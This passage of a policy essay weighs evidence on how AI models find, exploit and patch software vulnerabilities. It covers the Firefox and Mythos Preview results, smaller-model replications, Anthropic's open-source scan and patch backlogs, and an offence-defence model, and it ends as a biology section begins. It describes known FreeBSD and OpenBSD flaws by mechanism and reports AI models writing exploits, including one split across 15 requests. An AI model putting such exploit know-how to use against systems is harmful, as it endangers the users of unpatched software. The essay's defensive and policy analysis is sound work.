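The best-known evidence that the choice of model matters comes from Firefox. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff spent two weeks searching the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this as over ten times the earlier result.

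However, much more than the model had changed. Anthropic's researchers had worked from outside Mozilla, starting with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and going on to nearly 6,000 C++ files. After receiving their reports, Mozilla's engineers built their own search system on top of their fuzzing equipment. It ran many agents in parallel and gave each one a file to search. The agents wrote and ran test cases, so the system could discard any suspected flaw it couldn't reproduce. Neither company's account gives the cost or running time of Mozilla's search.

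The two counts may use different units, since each of the 22 vulnerabilities had its own catalogue number, while the 271 are single bugs that Mozilla grouped under a few shared numbers. But 180 of the 271 were high-severity, about 13 times the earlier 14, so minor bugs don't explain the difference. Mythos Preview was also at a disadvantage because it searched after Opus 4.6 had found some of the easier flaws.

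Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results to both better models and better tooling. Even with Opus 4.6, the new tooling found what the engineers call an impressive number of previously unknown flaws in code that requires complex reasoning. Of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April, roughly 37 came from running other models through the same tooling, which is more than the 20 to 30 Mozilla fixed by all methods in a typical month of 2025. Switching to Mythos Preview improved every stage, from spotting a flaw to explaining it.

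Brian Grinstead, one of the engineers, reportedly put the split between tooling and model at "a cheap 50/50" on a podcast, according to jc-aiwiki's *Mozilla Firefox Mythos security harness*, a set of third-party notes. If the two effects multiply and each contributed equally to the twelvefold increase, each was worth a factor of

√12 ≈ 3.5

That is only a rough guess, but it suggests that with a cap just below Mythos Preview, Mozilla would have lost a lot but still been several times better off than before. A proper test would run both models through the same system on the same version of Firefox, and Mozilla's account doesn't include one.

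Mythos Preview was much less useful for curl, the file-transfer program, where it found one low-severity flaw. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more. A penetration tester who reviews the dispute in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that curl is unusually well audited and has fewer features to attack than a browser. A stronger model finds few new flaws once others have removed most of them.

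### Smaller models on two of Mythos's flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave several examples of software flaws the model had found. Other researchers soon tried to find these flaws with public models, and most of them tried the same two.

One flaw is in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The faulty code copies a caller's credentials into a 128-byte space that already holds 32 bytes, without checking their length. The credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, so the copy can run 304 bytes past the end of that space. This is much the same mistake as the false length in the image library.

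The other, in OpenBSD, is 27 years old and much subtler. A computer that sends data over the internet keeps a list of the pieces that haven't arrived. The numbers on the pieces wrap round to zero, like a car's odometer, so an attacker can choose a number that seems both earlier and later than another. Sending that number empties the list just before the code tries to add to its end, and the machine crashes.

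In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the faulty function and some background. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and Fort's prompt had told the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap round, which is a large part of the answer. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, so he has a commercial interest in showing that defenders don't need Mythos.

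The models were much worse at recognising safe code. After a reader's challenge, Fort ran six of them three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, correctly called the code safe every time. A model that calls everything dangerous will also flag every real flaw, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it looks.

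Three other groups made the models do more of the searching. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared whole files with single functions, using five models and eight runs each. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a model first divided the file into sections, and a separate agent then searched each section. Both companies sell security tools. At University College London, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models for *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They call one Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list is for a model dated May 2025, so their result is probably weak evidence about Opus 4.7.

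| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with background | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep | The function | Found in all 8 runs by Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mostly explained by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; missed by Gemini |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Main finding in 2 of 8 runs by GPT-5.4, never by the other four | Fully explained in none of 40 runs |
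| Vidoc Security | The file, divided up by the model | Found in 3 of 3 runs by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 by Opus 4.6, 0 of 3 by GPT-5.4 |
| David and Gervais | The whole file | 3 of 3 by GPT-5.5, 1 of 3 by the Claude model, 0 of 3 by Kimi K2 | None in 9 attempts |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's, where agents divided up the work without human help. The prompts and marking also differed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that dividing up the work can substitute for a good deal of model strength.

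Model strength still mattered, because GPT-5.4 failed on the OpenBSD flaw with the same method. Vidoc tried two more of Mythos's findings, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, and neither model fully reproduced them.

David and Gervais gave the models a harder test. They allowed 15 minutes for each stage and didn't let the models run the programs. In 54 attempts, the three models submitted 53 suspected flaws, six of which were the intended ones. Some of the others may have been real, but somebody would have had to check them all.

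### Searching a whole codebase

In all these tests, somebody had already picked the right file. In *System Over Model*, Fort instead searched the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, mainly with OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano. For each file, the model wrote a short security briefing, looked for flaws and then reviewed its own findings over several rounds. The search took ten hours. Model fees for this search, a scan of OpenBSD and all his comparisons came to less than $100 in total.

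Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the review. Fort ranked them and used AI coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40 more closely. Several were real. FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed one, and the security team began investigating what seems to be a 26-year-old memory error. So a very small model can point to unknown flaws in an important program, though the later checks needed a person and probably stronger models.

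False alarms build up quickly at this scale. A model that wrongly flagged only one file in a hundred would produce

35,000 × 0.01 = 350

false alarms in FreeBSD alone. Small models spotted the known FreeBSD flaw in most of Fort's trials on that one file. In a full scan, however, the finding would also have to rank high enough for someone to read it. Fort also accepts that his simple scanner would miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found with its full system.

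*Antiproof* (2026) deals with false alarms by requiring proof that an attacker could use the flaw. Its system flagged 17,574 suspected flaws in 50 widely used projects but accepted proof for only 510, about one in 34. It also reproduced the OpenBSD and FreeBSD findings for $0.46 and $1.73. Anthropic had spent about $20,000 on roughly a thousand runs searching OpenBSD, but it was looking for unknown flaws, so the costs aren't directly comparable.

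In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort also cites public credits for finding flaws, noting that a Berkeley tracking project ranks AISLE first in three of eight categories. This is better evidence than a test on known flaws, because the maintainers had to accept the reports. But AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record shows what a good system can do with available models, not that small models are enough.

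### Model, tools and running time

Some 2026 papers keep the model fixed and change its tools, or the reverse. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) searched a real program whose flaws were not yet public. "Harness" here means all the software around a model, which is broader than its meaning in fuzzing. In one experiment, they gave four models a more detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another. They scored the flaws each model found, giving more points for serious ones.

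The score rose by 86% for a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, by 36% for the mid-tier GLM-5.1 and by 20% for Composer-2.5, a strong but cheap model. It rose by only 2% for GPT-5.5, the frontier model in the test. Each percentage is relative to the model's own starting score, so a big rise may still mean few extra flaws. In a wider comparison, Galea Curmi and Wilde found that strong cheaper models could match the frontier models' yield at about a tenth of the cost. The frontier models' advantage was making few false reports, which saves maintainers work.

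Tests on commercial programs without source code gave a similar result. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), Opus 4.6 found 49 of 64 vulnerable functions with a standard coding agent and 62 once the researchers added specialised tools. Its false alarms fell from 17 to 4. GPT-5.4 had much less room to improve, since it started at 61, and it reached 64 with the tools.

In August 2026, Semgrep tested Mythos on one type of website flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records, for example by changing the number in a web address. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws, which put it 15th of 17. Claude Opus 5 found the most, 38%, and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, found 16% for about $4 a run.

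Mythos was at a disadvantage in this test. It could run only in Anthropic's own tool, which was also looking for many other kinds of flaw, and Semgrep marked its answers by a different method. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful because Semgrep ran it with three sets of tools, and the highest share of flaws it found was 6.5 times the lowest. Semgrep sells one of the three, so it has an interest in showing that tools matter, but even a much smaller difference would be important.

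Tools matter more for some jobs than for others. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could tell if a known flaw in a borrowed component affects the program that uses it. GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well with two sets of tools, although it used around four times as many tokens with one of them. Better tools probably help most when a model has to search, since they show it where to look.

Running a model more often also helps. If each run has an independent chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

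1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in 2 of Semgrep's 8 whole-file runs. At that rate of about 25% per run, ten runs would have about a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Defenders who own the code can keep trying, but false alarms also increase with every run, and more runs don't help if a model has no chance of finding the flaw.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on a December 2025 version of Windows containing 228 flaws that Microsoft would fix over the next nine months. The main test found 58 of them. Repeated runs kept finding more flaws, including 125 that still worked against the September 2026 version. But a GLM model discovered one flaw in a function that the other six models had all examined early on, evidently without recognising the problem. Galea Curmi and Wilde similarly reported that one in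 seven confirmed flaws was found by only one model. A defender may therefore gain more from running a second, different model than from running the first one again.

### Exploiting and repairing

Writing exploits depends much more on the strength of the model than finding flaws does. Ben Asher and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. It succeeded with two of them after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Those exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections. In a later test on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview turned a crash into a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The tests were not identical, but the gap between the two models' results is very large.

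*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a comparison on Chrome's JavaScript engine that showed a similar gap. Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

The working FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw leaves room for only 304, so Mythos split the attack across 15 separate requests. None of the small models Fort tested proposed this, though some suggested shorter attacks that might have worked. Fort didn't test those attacks.

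Defenders usually need exploits less than attackers do. Mozilla generally doesn't write one before fixing a memory error. It assumes that any memory error could be exploited with enough effort, and it can start a repair from AddressSanitizer's crash report. A cap adopted just before Mythos Preview would therefore have taken less from Mozilla than from an attacker who hoped to rent or steal the model. This is one of the better arguments for a cap, though Mythos Preview now exists, and future models may improve at finding flaws and at exploiting them by different amounts.

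Some defenders need stronger models to confirm flaws. In the tests on commercial programs without source code, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 confirmed only 12.5% of the flaws it was given, compared with 67.5% for Opus 4.6. A company with hundreds of suspected flaws may need a model that can confirm them to decide which to repair first. Penetration testers also have to show that a break-in would work.

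Repair seems to depend less on having the newest model, but the evidence is thinner. Two simple agents using a model from early 2025 together correctly repaired more than half of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge tests. Anthropic says its business customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Neither result shows how much more a stronger model would have repaired.

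Ben Asher and colleagues report that automatic checks like those in the competition systems greatly improve a model's patches, so better tools can probably make up for some of a model's weakness in patching too.

### Where specialised models get their skill

If small specialised models could find most flaws, defenders would have little to fear from a cap on large general ones. But Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work, and that its ability to find flaws "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Finding an unfamiliar flaw requires understanding what a programmer meant to do, which a model learns from a great deal of ordinary code and text.

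Small specialised models often get that understanding from larger ones by distillation. As *From SFT to RL* (2026) explains, the small model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher" model's written reasoning about code. But a model trained only on correct answers tends to have trouble with small differences, such as those between code before and after a security fix. This may be one reason some small models raise false alarms about repaired code.

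Reinforcement learning can help with this. The developer rewards the model when it succeeds at a task, such as naming the right file. The model can learn from its own mistakes this way and, in principle, do better than its teacher.

Cisco used both methods for Antares, a family of small open-weight models it released in July 2026 for vetted defenders, according to the policy group Aspen Digital. The models search a program's files for the likely location of a vulnerability. *Antares* (2026) argues that training for this task matters more than the number of parameters. But finding the location is only part of the job, and both methods start from an already trained language model.

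Google's specialised models probably have a similar origin. The name of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the restricted model in CodeMender, suggests that Google adapted it from the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The name of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber suggests the same kind of origin. The names aren't proof, but training a separate model from scratch would be an expensive way to get abilities Google already has in Flash. Team Atlanta also adapted its specialised model from a general one, Meta's Llama.

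None of these is a clear example of a bug-finder developed without a general model. But a specialised model doesn't necessarily need a new frontier model either, because today's models can serve as its starting point or its teacher. The final model can be small. One with 3.6 billion active parameters would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP only after

10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 3.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 46 trillion training tokens

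which is about three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Under accounting like Aguirre's, however, the teacher's training would count too.

Specialisation could help most with unusual software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that Mythos is likely to be weakest on programs unlike those in its training data, such as medical-device firmware and industrial control systems. The author reportedly advises AISLE, but the point is plausible because little of that code is public. A device maker could train a small model on its own code and past flaws, which might protect the hospitals that use its products better than a larger general model would.

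## Whether finding more flaws makes software safer

A stronger model helps defenders only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds and users install the fixes. Otherwise D, which stands for the harm defenders prevent in the inequality D > s × A, stays at zero. Anthropic's scan of open-source software is the largest public test so far, and its model has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them.

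### Anthropic's open-source scan

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these severe candidates. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If the unchecked ones are similar, the scan had found about

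6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

serious flaws. False alarms were therefore a fairly small problem, at least among the candidates that the model considered severe.

Handling the candidate flaws took longer than finding them. For each one, a firm had to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones.

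Anthropic also keeps a dashboard of flaws of every severity, which showed 97 patches in May. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) repeats that figure. The later figures come from the update that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, which includes flaws found by its other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
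| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the backlog grew. In the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic reported

(5,087 − 1,596) ÷ 164 ≈ 21 flaws a day

and maintainers patched

(629 − 97) ÷ 164 ≈ 3 a day.

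At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic never sent another.

These figures also give a rough value for the repair rate r in the earlier model of a head start. Maintainers fixed about 99 flaws a month, and on average about 3,000 reported flaws were open, so r was about 0.03 a month. The earlier example used 0.1, which left 45% of the flaws open after eight months. At 0.03, nearly 80% would still be open after eight months.

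### What the patch counts leave out

The true number of patches is probably higher than 629, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by searching the code with Claude. Almost two-thirds of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Some of these will be false alarms that never need a patch.

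The number of reports has problems too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell between October and November because the company stopped counting many duplicates among its own reports and some findings it had withdrawn. If the May total still contained duplicates, the real rate of new reports was a little above 21 a day.

Many reports are also recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw. In May this was a good explanation for the low patch count, since the scan had only just begun, but it explains much less of the November figure. The 90 days had run out by late August for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, and none for the 3,500 reported later, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of the early group.

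Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 14% of the severe flaws reported to them but only about 2% of the rest. Anthropic also says a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

### Schneier's and VulnCheck's criticisms

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." He objected most to having to take Anthropic's word for its results.

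Anthropic can't publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it has tried to address the trust problem with a public ledger. For each finding, the ledger contains a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed them. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding by the time the hash appeared in the ledger, but not that the flaw was real or important, or that the earlier dates Anthropic gives from its own records are correct.

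Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, examined the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). After an update in late August, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws there, while the dashboard showed 421. Among the findings whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Eighteen of the published flaws already had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

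Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings are real, because the ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That inference is weak because Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons, including edits to their wording, so a withdrawal is often no evidence of whether the flaw exists. But Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, so fixing a flaw it counts as real may protect nobody.

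The gap in severity ratings matters more for the argument about defenders. Anthropic's outside firms also lowered many of Claude's ratings, though less sharply than the maintainers did. Counting severe flaws by Claude's ratings alone therefore overstates how much protection fixing them would bring.

Garrity objects to how much Anthropic has claimed on the available evidence, not to access to strong models. He calls tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for discovering flaws, and thinks that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

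### The people who have to make the repairs

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, has described the same pressure on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. For years he complained about "AI slop", worthless reports generated with language models, and curl eventually closed its bug bounty. According to the blog's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the slop gave way around March 2026 to "high quality chaos", with reports good enough that maintainers could no longer dismiss them.

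Better bug reports can still do little to make software safer. Daniel Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a scanning project that used AI to find bugs in curl. Stenberg called the bugs' severity trivial and noted that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote, and he was considering whether curl should keep taking part in the project.

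Small flaws can be dangerous because an attacker may be able to combine several of them. Rocky Giglio, who runs a cloud security firm, makes this point in Kyle Alspach's article *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (2026). AI is good at finding such combinations, so a company that repairs only its highest-rated flaws may leave an attacker enough flaws to combine. But repairing the lower-rated flaws too means more work for volunteers who already have a backlog of reports.

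Rewards for finding flaws can make the imbalance worse. A bounty pays the person who finds a flaw, while the maintainer who has to repair it may get nothing. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, compares the situation to an economy in which prices rise while output stands still. Reports are multiplying without a matching rise in repairs, and the backlog has forced bounty programmes to close, including curl's and the Internet Bug Bounty run by the company HackerOne.

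Companies that own their code have patched flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, some 30 times the open-source rate. Anthropic says the main reason is that a company can tell its own paid engineers to fix its program, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer and a confidential exchange of reports.

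The two counts can't be compared fairly. The open-source count covers flaws from one company's scan, while the other covers all the customers using a product. Anthropic, which sells that product, doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 flaws or the number that its customers found but didn't fix. Even so, the customers made those repairs with a generally available model weaker than Mythos Preview. For an open-source project, another paid engineer might help more than another model.

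Large vendors seem to have the same advantage. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle is fixing flaws several times faster than before. Stronger models may well have increased D for companies like these, which can fix the flaws the models find.

Opponents of a cap can reply that future models will also repair flaws. Those models might write better patches, test them more thoroughly and spare maintainers most of the reading, and missing out on that help would be a real loss. But in the AI Cyber Challenge experiments, human reviewers rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed every automatic check, so for now somebody who understands the project has to look at each patch. Today's models could also do more of the checking than they do now, and a cap on new training wouldn't prevent that.

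### Organisations that patch slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides organisations into a "leading edge", which includes the big technology companies, and a much larger "trailing edge" that runs old software with few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

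Many of these businesses reasonably bet that they could get by with poor security. Attackers had limited time and far more weak targets than they could exploit, so they might never attack an unremarkable company. That bet gets riskier as attacks take less effort, and a better supply of patches doesn't help a company that doesn't install them.

Even organisations that measure their patching have been falling behind. This year's data breach report from the US telecoms company Verizon covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to deal with.

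The security firm Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for that analysis. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys by Saeed Abbasi (2026), repeats Verizon's description of "a treadmill picking up speed". The data end in October 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the new models didn't cause the decline. They have since found more flaws, adding to the load on a system that was already failing to deal with the old ones.

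Attackers can still exploit a flaw after it has been found and patched, as happened with Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. Anthropic lists the Ghost flaw, CVE-2026-26980, among those that Claude found. It lets an outsider read a site's database, including the keys that control the site. Ghost's developers released a patch in February 2026. In early May, the Chinese security company Qianxin began to see attackers using the flaw on sites that had not installed the patch. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* (2026) reports that the attackers had taken over more than 700 sites, including some belonging to Harvard and Oxford, and were using them to trick visitors into running malicious software. Qianxin warned many of the owners, but most didn't answer.

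One file used in the attacks was dated the day Ghost announced the patch. That suggests the announcement may have prompted the attacks, although anyone can forge a file's date. Attackers can certainly learn of a flaw from its patch. If the maintainers of the image library added a line that rejects any file whose stated length exceeds its real length, an attacker could tell from that line that the old version didn't compare the two.

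Ghost has more than 100,000 active sites, so the discovery may have protected far more owners than it harmed. Owners who installed the patch are safe from a flaw that somebody else could have found first, but the discovery probably made things worse for those who ignored it, at least for a while.

### When more investment favours attack

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

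Their first example is a ground invasion. If both armies are small, the defender can't cover the whole border, and an attacker can gather its troops at a gap. As both armies grow, the attacker at first gets more troops through. But the border has a limited length, so the defender eventually has enough troops to cover all of it.

Software works in a similar way, with flaws in place of gaps. Suppose a system contains N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. (In this model A and D are numbers of flaws, not amounts of harm as in the earlier inequality.) If the two sides search independently, defenders will have missed a share (N − D) ÷ N of whatever attackers find. The number of zero-days left to attackers is therefore

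A × (N − D) ÷ N

as long as neither side has found everything. With 100 flaws and equal effort, if each side finds 10, the attackers can expect 9 zero-days, because defenders will probably have missed nearly all of the same ones. If each side finds 50, attackers get 25. If each side finds 90, they are back to 9, and at 100 they have none. Attackers do best when both sides have found half the flaws.

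Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. Adding slow repair takes one more number. Let f be the share of the flaws found by defenders that they actually repair on the machines in use. If each side finds x flaws, attackers are left with

x × (N − f × x) ÷ N

| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Left to attackers if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 12% |
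|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80.3 |

Attackers now do best when x = N ÷ (2f). If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find (f ≤ ½), that point is at or above N, so every improvement in finding flaws helps attackers until both sides know all of them. Better search can help defenders only if they repair more than half of what they find.

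The 12% in the last column is the share of the flaws Anthropic reported that had a patch in November. It underestimates the share that will eventually be patched, since maintainers will go on patching, but it overstates protection because many users won't have installed the patches. While f may be close to 1 for a company that repairs its own code promptly, it is zero for a business that never updates, and each published patch also gives attackers a hint about how to exploit that business's software.

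This example assumes equal effort, but defenders could search harder than attackers. A company that searches its own source code before release might find 80 of 100 flaws while attackers find 20. If it repairs all 80, attackers can expect only 4 of their 20 to remain. Flaws repaired before release, as in the SQLite case, also never create a patch gap. Anthropic expects this approach to make software much safer in the long run, which seems plausible for new software.

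Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. They say that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders, because a flaw that both sides know of is no longer a zero-day. There is some evidence of this overlap. Somebody else had already fixed 18 of Anthropic's published findings, and in Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, six of seven confirmed flaws were found by more than one model. But overlap helps defenders much less when repair is slow, because both sides then know of a flaw that is still open.

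The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If programmers add them faster than defenders remove them, the software never reaches the favourable end of the curve. AI could make this more likely by writing much more code, or less likely by checking code more carefully.

Counting flaws leaves out other features of computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI won't shift them all in the same direction. Two of the attackers' advantages directly affect patching: defenders need their systems to keep working, and they have more bureaucracy to get through. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on a ward, while a criminal whose exploit fails can try another hospital.

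The effect of a cap depends on where on this curve it would stop both sides. If it came while search mostly helps attackers, the pause would give defenders time to repair flaws and so increase f. If it came when defenders were already repairing most of what they found, it would leave undiscovered some flaws that a better model could have removed. Organisations are at different points on the curve, so the same cap could protect a small water company and hold back Google.

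### Disclosures and attacks in 2026

Major software organisations are disclosing many more flaws. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted high and critical vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project. The monthly record was about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. They disclosed around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, about five times the old record.

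Given the timing, it is very likely that AI caused much of the rise, though Epoch AI notes that more people may also have looked for flaws. The sizes of the jumps are less certain, because organisations revise their severity ratings. Epoch AI first put June at over 3.5 times the record, but later corrections to the 2025 figures reduced this to just over three times.

A disclosure can be good news, because vendors usually publish a flaw in their own product when they have a fix for it. The July total therefore probably includes many repairs, and it may include flaws that had endangered users for years without anyone knowing. But the count can't show how many customers installed the fixes or whether attackers used any of the flaws. The graph could look the same whether software were becoming much safer or much more dangerous.

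VulnCheck's figures come closer to measuring harm. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%, so the number attacked fell relative to the number published.

The number of newly published flaws that came under attack within 31 days of publication stayed roughly level, at about 200, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share that attackers were already using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, which is close to the 23.6% that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives for 2024. The fall may therefore only be a return to normal after a bad year.

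The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which is bad for organisations that patch slowly. Neither zero-day attacks nor attacks in the first month had risen much, so most of the acceleration probably involved flaws that organisations had already had weeks to fix. The US government now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. According to Verizon, the typical organisation took 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using.

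Attackers seem to exploit flaws found with AI about as often as other flaws. Garrity matched 1,061 flaws found with AI against VulnCheck's records and found attacks on 14, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all flaws. One of the 14 was the Ghost flaw, the only one of Anthropic's findings with a confirmed attack at the time. This is mildly reassuring about publishing AI discoveries, but it is little evidence about flaws that attackers find with their own models, because attackers don't report those to a public catalogue and credit the AI.

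These results support Saxe's observation that better models had not caused a surge in break-ins, but they give less support to the claim that the models had made anyone safer. They also stop at the end of June, before the July rush of disclosures and when Anthropic's strongest models had only just come into wide use. Exploitation can follow a flaw's publication by months or years, but in July the training organisation SANS (2026) reported that attackers had started probing for a serious flaw in the core of WordPress, which runs a large part of the web, shortly after the flaw was announced.

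There is even less evidence on breaches. Verizon found that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of its annual report. But the report covers November 2024 to October 2025, which predates the models in question, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI, although they expect new models to make the problem worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

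Security companies have published other figures that sound alarming but are inconclusive. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws under attack doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, but that too was before Mythos Preview. Rapid7 (2026) also counted 881 American organisations that ransomware gangs had named as victims in the second quarter of 2026, but one quarter's total doesn't show whether the problem is growing. Recorded Future (2026) concluded that attackers in the first half of the year were mostly using AI to improve familiar methods.

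Direct evidence of harm prevented is rare. The best single example in Anthropic's account comes from a bank with access to Mythos Preview, where the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Stopping the transfer did not involve finding or patching a software flaw.

If Verizon keeps to its usual calendar, its next report will cover the year to October 2026 and be the first to include the months since Mythos Preview. But a rise in breaches could mean either that attackers had gained more from AI than defenders had, or that defenders had been too slow to fix the flaws AI found for them. Policymakers would need to know which, because a cap on new models would address the first problem but do little about the second.

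## AI for detecting and countering biological threats

Software defenders can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost. Defenders against a virus have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of vaccine, and they usually start work after people have begun to fall ill. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so an AI model that designed vaccines instantly would have shortened the wait by only two days.

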